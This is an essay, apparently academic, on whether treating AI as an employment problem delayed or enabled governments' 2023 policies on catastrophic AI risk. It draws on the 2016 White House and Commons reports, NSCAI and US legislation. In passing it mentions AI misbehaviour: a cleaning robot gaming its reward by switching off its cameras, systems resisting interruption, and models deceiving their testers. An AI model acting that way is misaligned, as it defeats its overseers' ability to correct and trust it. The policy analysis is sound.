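The main objection to the enabling view is that an existing office may resist a new issue instead of taking it on. Suppose a prime minister asks in 2023 who should handle the risk of losing control of AI, and the director of an AI and skills office says her team should. She has a budget and attends the relevant meetings, but she also has a staff of economists, targets for business adoption, and a strong incentive to describe the new risk as another obstacle to adoption. A country without her office might have hired specialists sooner.

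Kingdon's theory allows for this. Cairney and Zahariadis note that established policy communities may resist initiatives from less experienced advocates, and in early 2023 the people worried about loss of control were mostly newcomers to government. Stix makes the best argument for using existing institutions but also gives reasons to avoid them. They are hard to change once established, and building a new one that suits its purpose may be "quicker, cheaper and more effective". She adds that when the body requesting an analysis also sets the question, the analysts may repeat familiar narratives and miss new problems that are just as pressing.

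Comments added to the British notes in 2022 raise a similar worry. They drop the earlier view that governments had to recognise existential risk explicitly, but say governments should check that their ways of classifying and handling short-term risks would not become barriers if extreme risks appeared. Few people writing automation policy in 2016 probably made that check.

Defenders of the enabling view can reasonably answer that offices mostly fight over a new issue when it threatens their money or standing. In 2023, presidents and prime ministers took a personal interest in catastrophic risk, and they can overrule a reluctant director or set up a new body alongside the old one. Even then, the old office could lend staff, explain how to hire quickly, and say whom to call at each company. This supports a weaker version of the view, in which the older bodies helped whoever took over, but their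 own work did not become the policy on catastrophic risk.

### Traces the view should have left

If the jobs framing enabled the policies of 2023, there should be a traceable link between bodies that governments founded because of concerns about employment and the bodies that made those policies. The link might be a law that legislators amended, a budget that ministers extended or a committee whose advice they took. A link to an office founded to promote research or study ethics would show that early attention to AI helped, but it would be little evidence that the jobs framing did.

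If the jobs framing enabled later policy, some of the people who worked on automation should also have worked on catastrophic risk. The most convincing case would be an official who met AI researchers while working on automation and then used those contacts to set up model testing. If the new bodies recruited almost entirely from companies and universities, and reported directly to a head of government, the offices that had handled automation probably contributed little.

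Finally, governments that had such bodies should have acted faster than similar governments that did not. This is the hardest prediction to test, because countries with large AI industries had more reason both to create AI offices before 2023 and to worry about frontier models afterwards. Britain and the United States moved early, but they had both the offices and the companies. A more useful comparison would be between two countries with similar industries, only one of which had built institutions around automation before 2023.

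## The case that other causes mattered more than the jobs framing

Governments might have done much the same things in the same years whatever they had said about robots and retraining. If so, all three versions of history end with about the same readiness in 2023:

P(jobs) ≈ P(no discussion) ≈ P(loss of control).

People who hold this view can point to four other causes, each explaining a different part of what happened. Experts thought general AI was decades away, which would explain why governments waited. Economic competition, national security and ethics gave governments reasons for AI policy that had little to do with job losses. ChatGPT and GPT-4 let politicians see for themselves what they once had to take on trust. And researchers and funders outside government had spent years preparing the ideas and people that ministers turned to in 2023.

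### Expert opinion

The belief that human-level AI was distant outlasted the administration that held it in 2016. Harris (2021) told members of the US Congress in *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from their research service, that most analysts thought general AI unlikely for a decade or longer. That moved the earliest likely date only from about 2036, the 2016 estimate, to about 2031. Some researchers expected to reach general AI by refining existing methods, while others thought it would take a new breakthrough. Nearly a year before the briefing, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose on almost any subject.

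An official who followed this advice would have waited whether she treated AI as a problem of defence, ethics or employment. But the expert view that general AI was far off was a weaker excuse for ignoring misuse, because an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon long before it matched people at everything else.

### What American AI policy was about

The delay and enabling views both assume that governments mostly saw AI as a jobs problem. That seems only partly true of the United States.

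Schiff found that innovation was the main frame in 40 of the 63 federal documents he studied, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. The most common problem in the documents was the danger of missing out on AI's benefits. The workforce appears as a problem in 49 documents, but usually because the country had too few people with the skills to build AI. They contained much less about how to help people AI might put out of work. Calls for more training were very common, but hardly any documents proposed changes to the social safety net or to taxes.

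Congress barely discussed AI when the jobs debate was new, so talk of jobs can't have displaced much congressional discussion of loss of control over AI before 2017. Harris cites a count in which AI came up in the record of congressional proceedings at most nine times a year from 2011 to 2016, compared with 129 times in 2020.

The laws that followed were not mainly about jobs either. Harris identifies at least four AI measures from the Congress of 2019 and 2020, which dealt with defence and research, the government's own use of AI, deepfakes (realistic forgeries made with AI), and export finance to compete with China. One of them ordered a study of AI's effects on the workforce. Two of the hearings she lists were about work, while others covered subjects such as facial recognition, counterterrorism and human rights. Members still clearly cared about jobs. Harris puts the workforce first among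 the issues for Congress to consider, and begins with job displacement.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 1,477 Twitter posts about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019 and searched them for words associated with three frames. Innovation appeared in 417, ethics in 413 and competition with other countries in 187, with some posts counted more than once. The share of posts that used the ethics frame grew from almost zero to about half over the three years.

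This is less helpful than it looks for judging the jobs framing, because Schiff's list of ethics words includes terms for displacement and unemployment as well as "human control". A senator worried about truck drivers losing their jobs and a senator worried about humans losing control of AI would both have been counted under ethics.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four stories about AI: competition between nations, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. It therefore measured the jobs story separately, though in the news and not in government. Competition was the most common of the four. *Mainframes*, an earlier brief from the same think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, traced who used the competition story to motivate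 people. In the United States, they came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

Policy writers had similar priorities. Forty-two think tanks, civil society groups and companies published AI policy papers in 2019 and 2020, mostly on innovation and technology, international affairs and security, and industry and regulation. Workforce and labour was the fourth most common topic. Catastrophic risk was not among the 17 topics counted, although one topic combined safety with privacy and security. Federal spending leaned further towards security, with the Defense Department accounting for about $1.4 billion of the $1.8 billion that agencies spent on unclassified AI contracts in fiscal 2020.

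These counts are all American, and British or German figures might look different. The categories also overlap. For example, the White House's 2016 report on automation recommended investing in AI, so it would score well on innovation as well as jobs. Still, the counts make it hard to argue that worry about jobs kept loss of control off the agenda in Washington.

Framing could still have been important, but if it did delay American policy on catastrophic AI risk, the framing of AI as a race with China is a more likely cause than the jobs framing. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) summarises an argument by the policy analyst Adam Thierer that the Obama and Trump administrations both took a "light touch" towards AI and put growth first. A government that sees AI as a source of growth, or as a race with China, has a reason to avoid restraining its companies, while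 a government worried about unemployment has no such reason and might even welcome a slower pace.

### Two measures from security and disaster planning

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) is close to a test case, because its members approached AI with hardly any interest in automation. According to The Washington Times (2021), a 2018 defence bill created the commission, and members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose its members. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, its task was to recommend how to "advance the development" of AI to meet national security needs. Its executive director said Congress had given it the mission of maintaining the country's advantage, and thanked the agencies that had lent it civilian and military staff.

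The commissioners considered how AI systems could go wrong. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) has a chapter on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI-enabled warfare, and another on "establishing justified confidence" in AI systems. Both chapters concern control in a narrow sense, such as whether a weapon will do what its commander expects. None of the eight chapters on defending the country is devoted to general systems that people can no longer correct or stop. The commission's main advice was to spend billions of dollars and win the competition with China.

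The commission had technical knowledge, a large remit and access to the president and Congress. It had no retraining programme to defend, yet it still gave loss of control a small place at most. This is probably the best evidence for the third view, since it suggests that taking AI away from the labour economists would not have been enough. A supporter of the delay view could reply that Congress had asked the commission how to go faster, and the commission answered that question. But that reply is about the effect of frames in general, and it gives no particular reason to blame the jobs framing. The commission was also temporary. When it closed in 2021, it left recommendations but no permanent team to watch what advanced systems could do.

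The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 came from disaster planning. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced it in June 2022, and it became law that December as part of the annual defence bill. The act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to assess the risks over the next 30 years of events that could set back or end human civilisation, and to plan how to look after the public in such a catastrophe. The threats it lists include those from emerging technologies, alongside pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts.

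Schiff notes that in 2017 an office of the Department of Homeland Security examined seven common narratives about AI, including one called "Threat to Humanity". Until the 2022 act, the department had no duty to assess whether that narrative was true.

The act therefore assigned some responsibility for catastrophic risk, including risk from AI, and its sponsors had started work before ChatGPT existed, despite years of talk about jobs. But the act gave nobody the power to test a model or demand anything from a company, and it had little effect on the events of 2023. The research organisation RAND published the assessment required by the act, with AI among the risks, in October 2024, almost a year after the Bletchley summit.

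### What politicians could see in 2023

Chatbots showed policymakers what AI could do more convincingly than any report on automation could have. In 2016, ministers who worried about advanced AI had to rely on scientists, who disagreed with one another. From November 2022, ministers could ask ChatGPT to draft their speeches. GPT-4, a noticeably more capable model, followed in March 2023. That May, Senator Blumenthal opened his hearing with a recording of his own voice, cloned by software, reading remarks that ChatGPT had written.

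The mood in Congress changed quickly and then changed back. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes the debate at the time of that hearing as far more "fear-based" than it was two years later. In 2023, senators and witnesses were proposing new federal regulators, with licences and audits for AI systems. R Street, a free-market think tank, welcomed the later change, but the speed of both changes suggests that politicians were reacting more to events than to anything they had read in 2016.

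Schiff's Twitter study gives a baseline for how members of Congress responded to public posts about AI before ChatGPT. In weeks when the public posted about AI one standard deviation more than normal, members posted about 22 per cent more than their average. The increase was similar for posts about innovation, but for posts about ethics it was smaller and could easily have been chance. Schiff warns against treating these patterns as firm evidence of causation. If the patterns hold, though, public unease about AI had little influence on Congress before 2020, and something had changed by 2023. The obvious candidate is ChatGPT, which millions of people had tried by then.

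ChatGPT's release explains when governments responded better than how they responded. Every government saw the same chatbot at about the same time, yet only some built institutes to test frontier models. Much of what surprised ministers in 2022 was already visible to specialists in GPT-3 two years earlier. A government that employed people to follow the technology might have paid attention without a consumer product, so the argument that the jobs framing delayed policy still partly holds.

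### Ideas and people from outside government

The proposals of 2023 originated outside the automation debate. The two public warnings that spring came from non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. A small group of researchers had already been writing about how governments might handle advanced AI. Their work included the British notes from 2019 that advised keeping proposals ready for a crisis. Few of these researchers discussed employment at length.

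Philanthropic funding helped. CSET, the think tank that studied the competition frame, opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which was also a major funder of research on catastrophic AI risk. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival. He sat on the NSCAI and became head of RAND in 2022. His career shows that people who took extinction seriously could reach influential positions in American policy through national security rather than labour policy.

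This explanation also has a limit. Someone familiar with research on extinction sat on the NSCAI, and the commission still concentrated on beating China. A supply of ideas and people was not enough until politicians wanted them. Once they did, who was available mattered a good deal, because a government can hire a specialist in weeks but can't train one in that time. The network could have supplied those specialists whether or not anyone in government had spent the previous years on jobs. The enabling view could still be right about whether these outsiders found anyone useful to work with when they arrived.

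### Why governments did not prepare cheaply

The third view is hard to reconcile with the fact that, in 2016, governments had already heard that people might eventually lose control of advanced AI. Even if the experts were probably right that this was far off, preparing for the chance that they were wrong would have taken very few resources.

Experts were quite uncertain about the timing. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016 and combined their answers into a single forecast. It gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but also a 10 per cent chance within nine years, which weakens the case for waiting.

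Write p for the chance that general AI arrives early, V for the value of being ready if it does, and C for the cost of preparing. Preparing is worthwhile if

p × V > C.

Ten government specialists at $250,000 a year each, including overheads, would have cost $22.5 million over nine years. With p at 10 per cent, the team would have been worth having if readiness was worth more than $225 million, a tiny sum beside the harm in question. Its annual cost would have been about a quarter of one per cent of what American civilian agencies allocated to AI research in the 2020 fiscal year. This calculation assumes that the team would have made the government ready, and in 2017 the team would have had little to test. But even a team one-tenth as useful would have paid for itself if full readiness was worth $2.25 billion.

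Governments did take some small steps. Harris lists the safety and security of AI systems among the eight priorities of the 2019 federal plan for AI research. But governments do not seem to have followed this research funding with an office to read the results and warn a minister.

Supporters of the third view can offer several reasons for this. Officials may have taken "unlikely within 20 years" to mean "no", although governments do plan for other unlikely disasters. Hardly any voters were asking for such a team. In Washington, even a small team might have looked like a first step towards regulating an industry that both parties wanted to grow.

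These explanations are plausible, but the last is another argument about framing, and it is compatible with the delay view's claim that the jobs framing caused complacency. The evidence for that complacency is weaker than for the race with China, which influenced laws, budgets and a national commission.

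## What two official reports of October 2016 said about jobs and loss of control

The White House and a House of Commons committee both published reports that considered loss of control over AI on 12 October 2016, by coincidence. The National Science and Technology Council wrote the American report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which covered AI broadly and came out two months before the White House report on automation. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee wrote the British report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), after a six-month inquiry.

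The simplest form of the delay view predicts that such reports were written by people who thought mainly about labour and hardly noticed the problem of control. A weaker form predicts that they noticed the problem but left nobody to follow it up.

### Who wrote the White House report

The council coordinates science policy across the US government. Its subcommittee on machine learning and AI, formed in May 2016, wrote the report. Edward Felten of the White House science office led the subcommittee with Michael Garris, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where the government put its AI Safety Institute seven years later. Twenty departments and agencies and seven of the president's own offices sent representatives. The Labor Department, the Council of Economic Advisers and the National Economic Council had seats, as did the Defense Department, the CIA, the National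 Security Agency and the National Security Council.

The members' duties included watching for important AI milestones in government, in companies and abroad. In principle, a scientist could therefore have sent them a warning about loss of control, although most of them represented departments with other responsibilities.

The science office also held five public workshops between May and July, which more than 2,000 people attended. One in New York, co-hosted by the National Economic Council, covered social and economic effects. Another, in Pittsburgh on 28 June, covered safety and control. Its speakers included Dario Amodei, who signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023 as head of Anthropic. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he and five colleagues had just released, uses a cleaning robot to show how a machine can follow its instructions and still do the wrong thing.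 For example, if its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras. The subcommittee reprinted the paper's whole list of such problems.

Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the same workshop that extensive testing was the best protection against systems nobody fully understood. He suggested listing possible bad outcomes and building specialised tests for each. The AI Safety Institutes of 2023 took much the same approach. In 2016, however, the subcommittee asked federal agencies to check only the systems they themselves used to make decisions about individuals, and did not propose that the government test the systems companies were building.

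The October report has about two pages on safety and control and most of a page on general AI, compared with about one page on jobs. These page counts don't easily support the claim that interest in jobs had displaced discussion of control.

The White House also asked for written comments and received 161. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves, reprinted extracts from those that dealt with safety or the long term in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute listed four research topics that he considered ready to fund, including how to build systems that do not resist being interrupted. Andrew Critch of MIRI wanted AI researchers to learn the habits of computer security specialists, who try to break their own systems.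 Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI thought public money could help researchers start early on the problem of giving machines their users' values.

Others told the White House to ignore the subject. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of AI. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs. The main American society of AI researchers reported that most of its field was sceptical about superintelligence. But it suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them.

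In these extracts, the people most worried about control asked mainly for research, though MIRI chose the extracts and may have left out other requests. MIRI called the White House's report "very promising" because officials had acknowledged the risk and recommended investing in research on it. The people who might have objected to the government's decision to wait did not seem to see it as a defeat.

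### Why officials postponed the problem

The passage on general AI is one of very few official texts from before 2023 to describe loss of control in the strict sense. It explains how an intelligent machine might design a better one, which might design a better one still, until people could no longer understand or control the results. Humans would then be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It describes the scenario as a long-standing subject of science fiction to which some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention.

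They then gave an argument for setting it aside:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The best way to prepare for the distant risks is to deal with present ones, such as security, privacy and safety, while funding research on more advanced systems.
4. Long-term concerns should therefore have "little impact on current policy".

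They allowed that prudence called for some attention to harmful superintelligence. It just shouldn't be the main driver of policy.

The first step, that general AI was very unlikely within 20 years, was less secure than the report made it sound. The report cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied thought general AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, only 24 years away. To explain why forecasting AI was difficult, it also cited a review of 50 years of technology forecasts, which found that predictions more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin flip. That finding applies equally to the report's own 20-year forecast.

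The argument still depends on the forecast of when general AI will arrive. The second step, that the right policies are the same either way, seems to make the forecast unnecessary, but the report claimed this only for the near to medium term. If general AI might arrive within that period, the claim becomes much harder to believe.

Barack Obama reasoned similarly in an interview with Wired that autumn. MIRI quotes him as seeing "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was approaching. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" could work out what to do. On jobs, he expected Americans to spend the next 10 or 20 years debating whether a universal income was the right response to automation.

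Obama was therefore in no hurry over either problem, but he expected his own generation to deal with jobs and a later one to deal with loss of control. His plan for loss of control also depended on somebody watching the benchmarks.

### Whether the same policies would do in either case

The claim that the same policies suit both cases is the most important in the White House report, because it turns a guess about the future into a reason for doing nothing special. It can be made precise. Write p for the chance that the fears about general AI are justified, C for what a policy costs, B for its benefit if they are justified, and b for its benefit if they are not. The policy is worth adopting if

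p × B + (1 − p) × b > C.

When b is larger than C, and B is at least as large as b, the policy is worth adopting whatever p is. The subcommittee in effect claimed that nearly every sensible policy for the near to medium term met these conditions.

Much of what the subcommittee recommended would help with both current AI and more advanced systems. Research on how to verify a learning system makes driverless cars safer and would also help with more advanced systems, as would better computer security. The subcommittee also told agencies to recruit senior technical experts and give them "seats at the table" when writing rules for products containing AI. A government that had followed this advice would have been better prepared to address catastrophic AI risk in 2023, even if nobody in it had thought about superintelligence.

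However, the experts the subcommittee had in mind would mostly have worked on things like cars and drones, since its main example was the Department of Transportation. Certifying drone software teaches an engineer a lot about rare failures, but not how to find out whether a general-purpose model is deceiving its testers. A government is unlikely to pay for work on detecting deception unless it gives fears of losing control at least some weight.

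Access to models raises the same problem. A regulator worried only about faulty products can usually wait until a company has a product to sell, but someone worried about loss of control wants to examine a system before its release, and perhaps during training. In 2016 the government had no plan to ask for such early access, and the companies had no particular reason to offer it.

The subcommittee's argument is weakest for powers over developers. A law that let officials delay or stop the release of a model would impose real costs on companies, and might bring little benefit if the fears were unfounded. Suppose, for illustration, that such a law costs 10 units and is worth 2 if the fears are unfounded. If p, the probability that the fears are justified, is 10 per cent, the law is worth passing when B, its benefit if they are justified, is above 82. The threshold rises to 802 if p is 1 per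 cent. Whether to pass such a law therefore depends heavily on how likely the danger is, a question the subcommittee thought it could leave open.

Even where the two cases call for the same kind of policy, they may call for different amounts of it. Someone who thinks there is a serious chance of losing control of AI will want to spend far more on safety research than someone who wants reliable cleaning robots. Laws and testing teams also take years to create, so a government that waits until it is sure it needs them may get them too late.

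Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had put a more careful version of the argument to MPs that May. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May, he agreed that legislators should not yet try to settle the long-term questions. But he thought that any rules they made for current systems should still work if those systems became radically more capable, since arrangements tend to stick once set up. His version also lets a government put off the hardest decisions, but it requires the government to check its present policies against the possibility that the fears are right, a check the White House report does not include.

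### What became of the milestones

In case it was wrong, the subcommittee recommended that its members monitor AI, report regularly to senior administration officials, and keep an up-to-date list of milestones. It also wanted the government to watch progress in other countries, and asked companies to tell the government about their progress, including whether they expected to reach a milestone soon.

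These recommendations are somewhat inconsistent with the claim that long-term concerns should hardly affect policy. Some of the milestones were meant to show that general AI might be approaching, and knowing that matters much more if general AI could be dangerous.

Researchers at the workshops and related meetings had suggested three kinds of sign:

- One system handling a wider range of loosely defined tasks. The example was a robot that could do all the housework a person can.
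- A single method replacing several that researchers had used for different problems.
- Progress on particular technical challenges, above all "transfer learning", in which a system applies what it learned from one task to others. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might, for instance, quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

The list turned out to be rather good. By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write verse after seeing a few examples of each, without separate training for any of them. That is very close to the third sign and a fair example of the second. The first sign was misleading, because no robot could clean a whole house as well as a person even when ChatGPT came out. An official who tracked the full list, rather than only the robot, would have had good reason to alert superiors in 2020.

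It is unclear whether anybody sent such a note. The administration that had asked for the monitoring left office in January 2017, three months after the report appeared, and its senior science and technology officials left too. The post of White House science director was then vacant for almost two years. The subcommittee survived, and in 2018 the Trump administration placed it under a new Select Committee on AI, which focused mainly on research and American leadership. But no administration seems to have published an updated list of milestones or regular reports on progress towards them. Any such reports that officials wrote in private had no visible effect on policy before ChatGPT.

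The change of president probably explains part of this, but the recommendations also came with no budget, full-time staff or legal duty, so any administration could let them lapse without announcing it. They also depended on the goodwill of companies. The 2016 report had warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive, and in March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or how it was trained. Later that year, President Biden's executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, which the 2016 report had only asked them to do.

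This is better evidence for the delay view than anything in the report's pages on jobs. Someone had the task of watching for advanced AI, and that work seems to have gradually stopped. But nothing suggests a retraining programme replaced it. A change of government and a weak mandate are enough to explain what happened.

### What British MPs heard

The Commons committee began its inquiry after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses over two days. The White House happened to hold a workshop on each of those days.

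MPs raised loss of control themselves. Nicola Blackwood, the committee's chair, opened the first hearing by mentioning Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". Another member, Jim Dowd, asked whether the public feared that people were creating something they might not be able to control. Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, called such fears understandable and then talked about regulation and the accident rates of driverless cars in California. Blackwood closed that session by offering to draw everyone back from the "apocalyptic abyss".

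The mood was friendly, though the participants were somewhat embarrassed by the subject. Cotton-Barratt spoke next and told the MPs that the average expert in several surveys gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He added that a change on this scale deserved attention even if it was decades off.

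Michael Osborne, who had produced the famous automation estimates with Carl Benedikt Frey, answered questions about both jobs and loss of control at the second hearing, on 28 June (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). He said new occupations would appear but might pay less than the ones they replaced. For example, a truck driver who lost her job to a self-driving vehicle might end up in service work for much lower wages.

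Tania Mathias, a Conservative MP, then asked Osborne how anyone could check that a system that learns and adapts was still working as its makers intended. She called this "the Hollywood question". Osborne disagreed with that label and said the question was critical for the whole field. He said researchers had concentrated on slightly better performance at well-defined tasks and had treated understanding their algorithms as secondary. Mathias also asked whether people could build a machine with human values. Osborne replied that the difficulty was knowing what human values were, and the discussion ended with a joke.

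The scholar most closely associated with the jobs debate was also one of the witnesses who took the control problem seriously, so an official who invited him to talk about employment could have learned about both. This is a small piece of evidence that treating AI as a jobs problem enabled policy on catastrophic risk, though it depends on someone asking him about control.

### What the committee took from each side

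The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee gave a whole chapter of its report to jobs and skills. It cited Frey and Osborne's estimate that 35 per cent of British jobs were at high risk from automation within 10 to 20 years, and a Bank of England estimate that up to 15 million jobs were at risk. It asked the government to publish its overdue digital strategy and to prepare people for lifelong retraining.

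More oddly, the committee quoted existential-risk researchers mainly on other subjects. Early in the report, it quoted the warning by Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". But it quoted Cotton-Barratt on medical privacy, on making AI decisions easier to understand, and on Britain's intellectual leadership in studying the effects of AI. The MPs did not mention his 10 per cent estimate for the 2020s. They wrote that people were still debating when general AI might be achieved and whether it was possible at all. They even quoted the Global Priorities Project, a body partly run from the Future of Humanity Institute, as saying that new and unimaginable kinds of work might replace the jobs automation destroyed, as had happened in the Industrial Revolution.

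The committee's report discusses control in four paragraphs under the heading "Verification and validation". They include Osborne's answer to Mathias, a reference to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and a description of work by Google DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch" that an AI system would not learn to avoid. The committee concluded that the ethical issues needing attention were verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. Readers already worried about loss of control would recognise it in "verification" and "safety", but those words would probably make most other readers think of driverless cars.

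The MPs had the chance to ask more. Three of them visited DeepMind in June 2016 and met two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, who stressed that safety was extremely important. Hassabis was another of the company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

### The call for a standing commission

The existential-risk institutes had more influence on the committee's main governance recommendation. In a joint submission, the Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two allied organisations proposed a commission like Mary Warnock's in the 1980s on the ethics of in vitro fertilisation. The innovation charity Nesta wanted a Machine Intelligence Commission with powers like those of a former royal commission on pollution.

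Warnock's inquiry had led to a permanent regulator for fertility treatment, which a computer scientist who gave evidence to the committee called a good model. But the committee thought it too soon to regulate AI as a whole, and recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute. The commission would study the social, ethical and legal implications of AI, establish principles for its development, promote public debate, and advise the government on any regulation needed to place "limits to its progression".

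Those last words were broad enough that the commission might have spent the years before ChatGPT considering when Britain should restrain AI development and who should do it. It would have had no power to inspect companies, but it would have given Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues a permanent body to advise.

Ministers did not create the proposed body. The closest thing they set up was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which they announced in the November 2017 budget and which dealt mainly with the use of data and existing kinds of AI. Britain therefore lost an early chance to make somebody responsible for the limits of AI development. The proposal had come partly from people worried about extinction, and MPs of several parties had endorsed it.

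The government's evidence to the committee suggests that a more general lack of interest, rather than the jobs framing, caused this. Its first submission named experts and institutes that were discussing AI and employment, but gave ministers no part in the discussion. When the committee pressed the point, the government agreed that it had a role in managing the risks, and said it would keep working with the national academies and others.

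The government was not handling the jobs question well either. The UK Commission for Employment and Skills, a public body, had published a study in 2014 of how people might work in a more automated future. The committee found no sign that the government had engaged with the findings, and in July 2016 ministers announced that the body would close. Britain in 2016 therefore does not fit the delay view, in which a well-staffed group of labour specialists dominated AI policy and had no interest in loss of control.

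### Why only jobs got a second report

Both reports show that governments had not simply overlooked loss of control. The American report describes the danger plainly and explains why officials would leave it for later. The British report mentions the danger and draws on institutional advice from people who study it, but is mostly about other subjects.

The White House's next steps fit the delay view better. The subcommittee called for a further report on automation by the end of the year, assigned it to a separate White House working group, and received it in December. On loss of control, it asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to keep working towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". That request had no deadline and did not commit the government to anything.

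There were good reasons for the difference. Economists had wages and job descriptions to analyse, while a second report on control would have had little to examine besides thought experiments and examples involving cleaning robots. The public comments also gave little support for new rules. Most people who commented on regulation thought broad regulation of AI unwise, and most of the safety researchers MIRI quoted wanted grants.

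Even without an advanced system to study, officials could have worked out what legal powers the president would have if a company reported that general AI was close, which agency would examine the system, and whom the company should call. A few lawyers and computer scientists could have written this down in the autumn of 2016, and the next administration would have learned from it why the milestones mattered.

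The jobs framing may have had some influence here, since voters cared about employment, the president was talking about it, and economic advisers were ready to write the next report. But the subcommittee did not present jobs and loss of control as competing for attention. The reasons it gave for waiting on loss of control were that general AI was far off and that ordinary policies would do for now. Neither reason depended on the October report's page on jobs.

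## What the first US AI bodies were for and what was used in 2023

In 2016, White House officials asked colleagues to watch for general AI, but no law required it, and the monitoring seems to have stopped. Congress partly turned the request into a legal duty at the start of 2021. It called for an AI office in the White House and a committee of outside experts, and gave the government's standards agency new work on AI. All of this was under way before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

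These bodies are the best American test of the enabling view, which needs a link from worry about employment to the policies of 2023.

### The FUTURE of AI Act

In December 2017, Senators Todd Young, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Representatives John Delaney and Pete Olson introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act. (The letters stand for "Fundamentally Understanding the Usability and Realistic Evolution".) Their announcement, Senator Todd Young's *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), complained that no part of the federal government had "ownership" of the advancement of AI. They wanted the Commerce Department to take the lead and appoint an advisory committee, which would report within 18 months on four concerns:

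- Changes in the workforce, including how to train people for workplaces that use AI.
- Privacy.
- A climate of innovation that would keep American companies competitive.
- AI without bias.

The sponsors' announcement of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) put the workforce first, but the bill itself puts competitiveness first and the workforce second. Jobs still appear throughout the bill. The committee it proposed would have advised on rapid retraining for displaced workers and studied whether AI and robots would destroy jobs or create them. Two of the committee's 19 voting members would have come from labour organisations, and the Labor and Education Departments would have had non-voting seats. The bill reserved no seat for the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

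The sponsors asked for advice on both narrow AI and general AI, which they defined as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person across cognitive, emotional and social behaviour. But whether people could keep control of such a system was not among the ten topics for advice or the twelve specific subjects for study. The closest item was who would be responsible if an AI system broke the law.

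The bill's sponsors thought about machines as capable as people and then asked about retraining, bias, privacy and American competitiveness. This is quite good evidence that a frame can shape the questions people ask. But jobs were only one part of that frame, and the bill never became law in this form.

### Whether the 2017 bill fed into the 2020 law

The law that did pass began as a different bill, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Science Committee, introduced it in March 2020. Congress put a version of it into the annual defence bill, which President Trump vetoed. Both houses overrode the veto, and the defence bill became law on 1 January 2021.

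The FUTURE bill's sponsors had also introduced a new Senate version in May 2020, which was approved in committee in July, according to ProPublica's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020* (2020). A House version went that same month to the Science Committee, which had also written the Johnson and Lucas bill, and died there, according to LegiScan's *US HB7559* (2020).

Sponsors have since given different accounts of where the law came from. When the defence bill passed the House in December 2020, the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage AI Initiative* (2020) traced the AI provisions to the Johnson and Lucas bill. The two leaders thanked the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cantwell was the senior Democrat, but did not mention the FUTURE bill. *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021),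 a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, also omits the FUTURE bill and names the House bill and another Senate bill as the forerunners. But Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) says the 2020 FUTURE bill "created" NAIAC, the president's advisory committee on AI.

The wording of the three texts mostly settles the matter:

| Feature of the advisory committee | FUTURE bill, 2017 | House draft, March 2020 | Law, January 2021 |
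|---|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | Commerce | Energy | Commerce |
| Advice on general AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advice on displaced workers | Yes | No | Yes |
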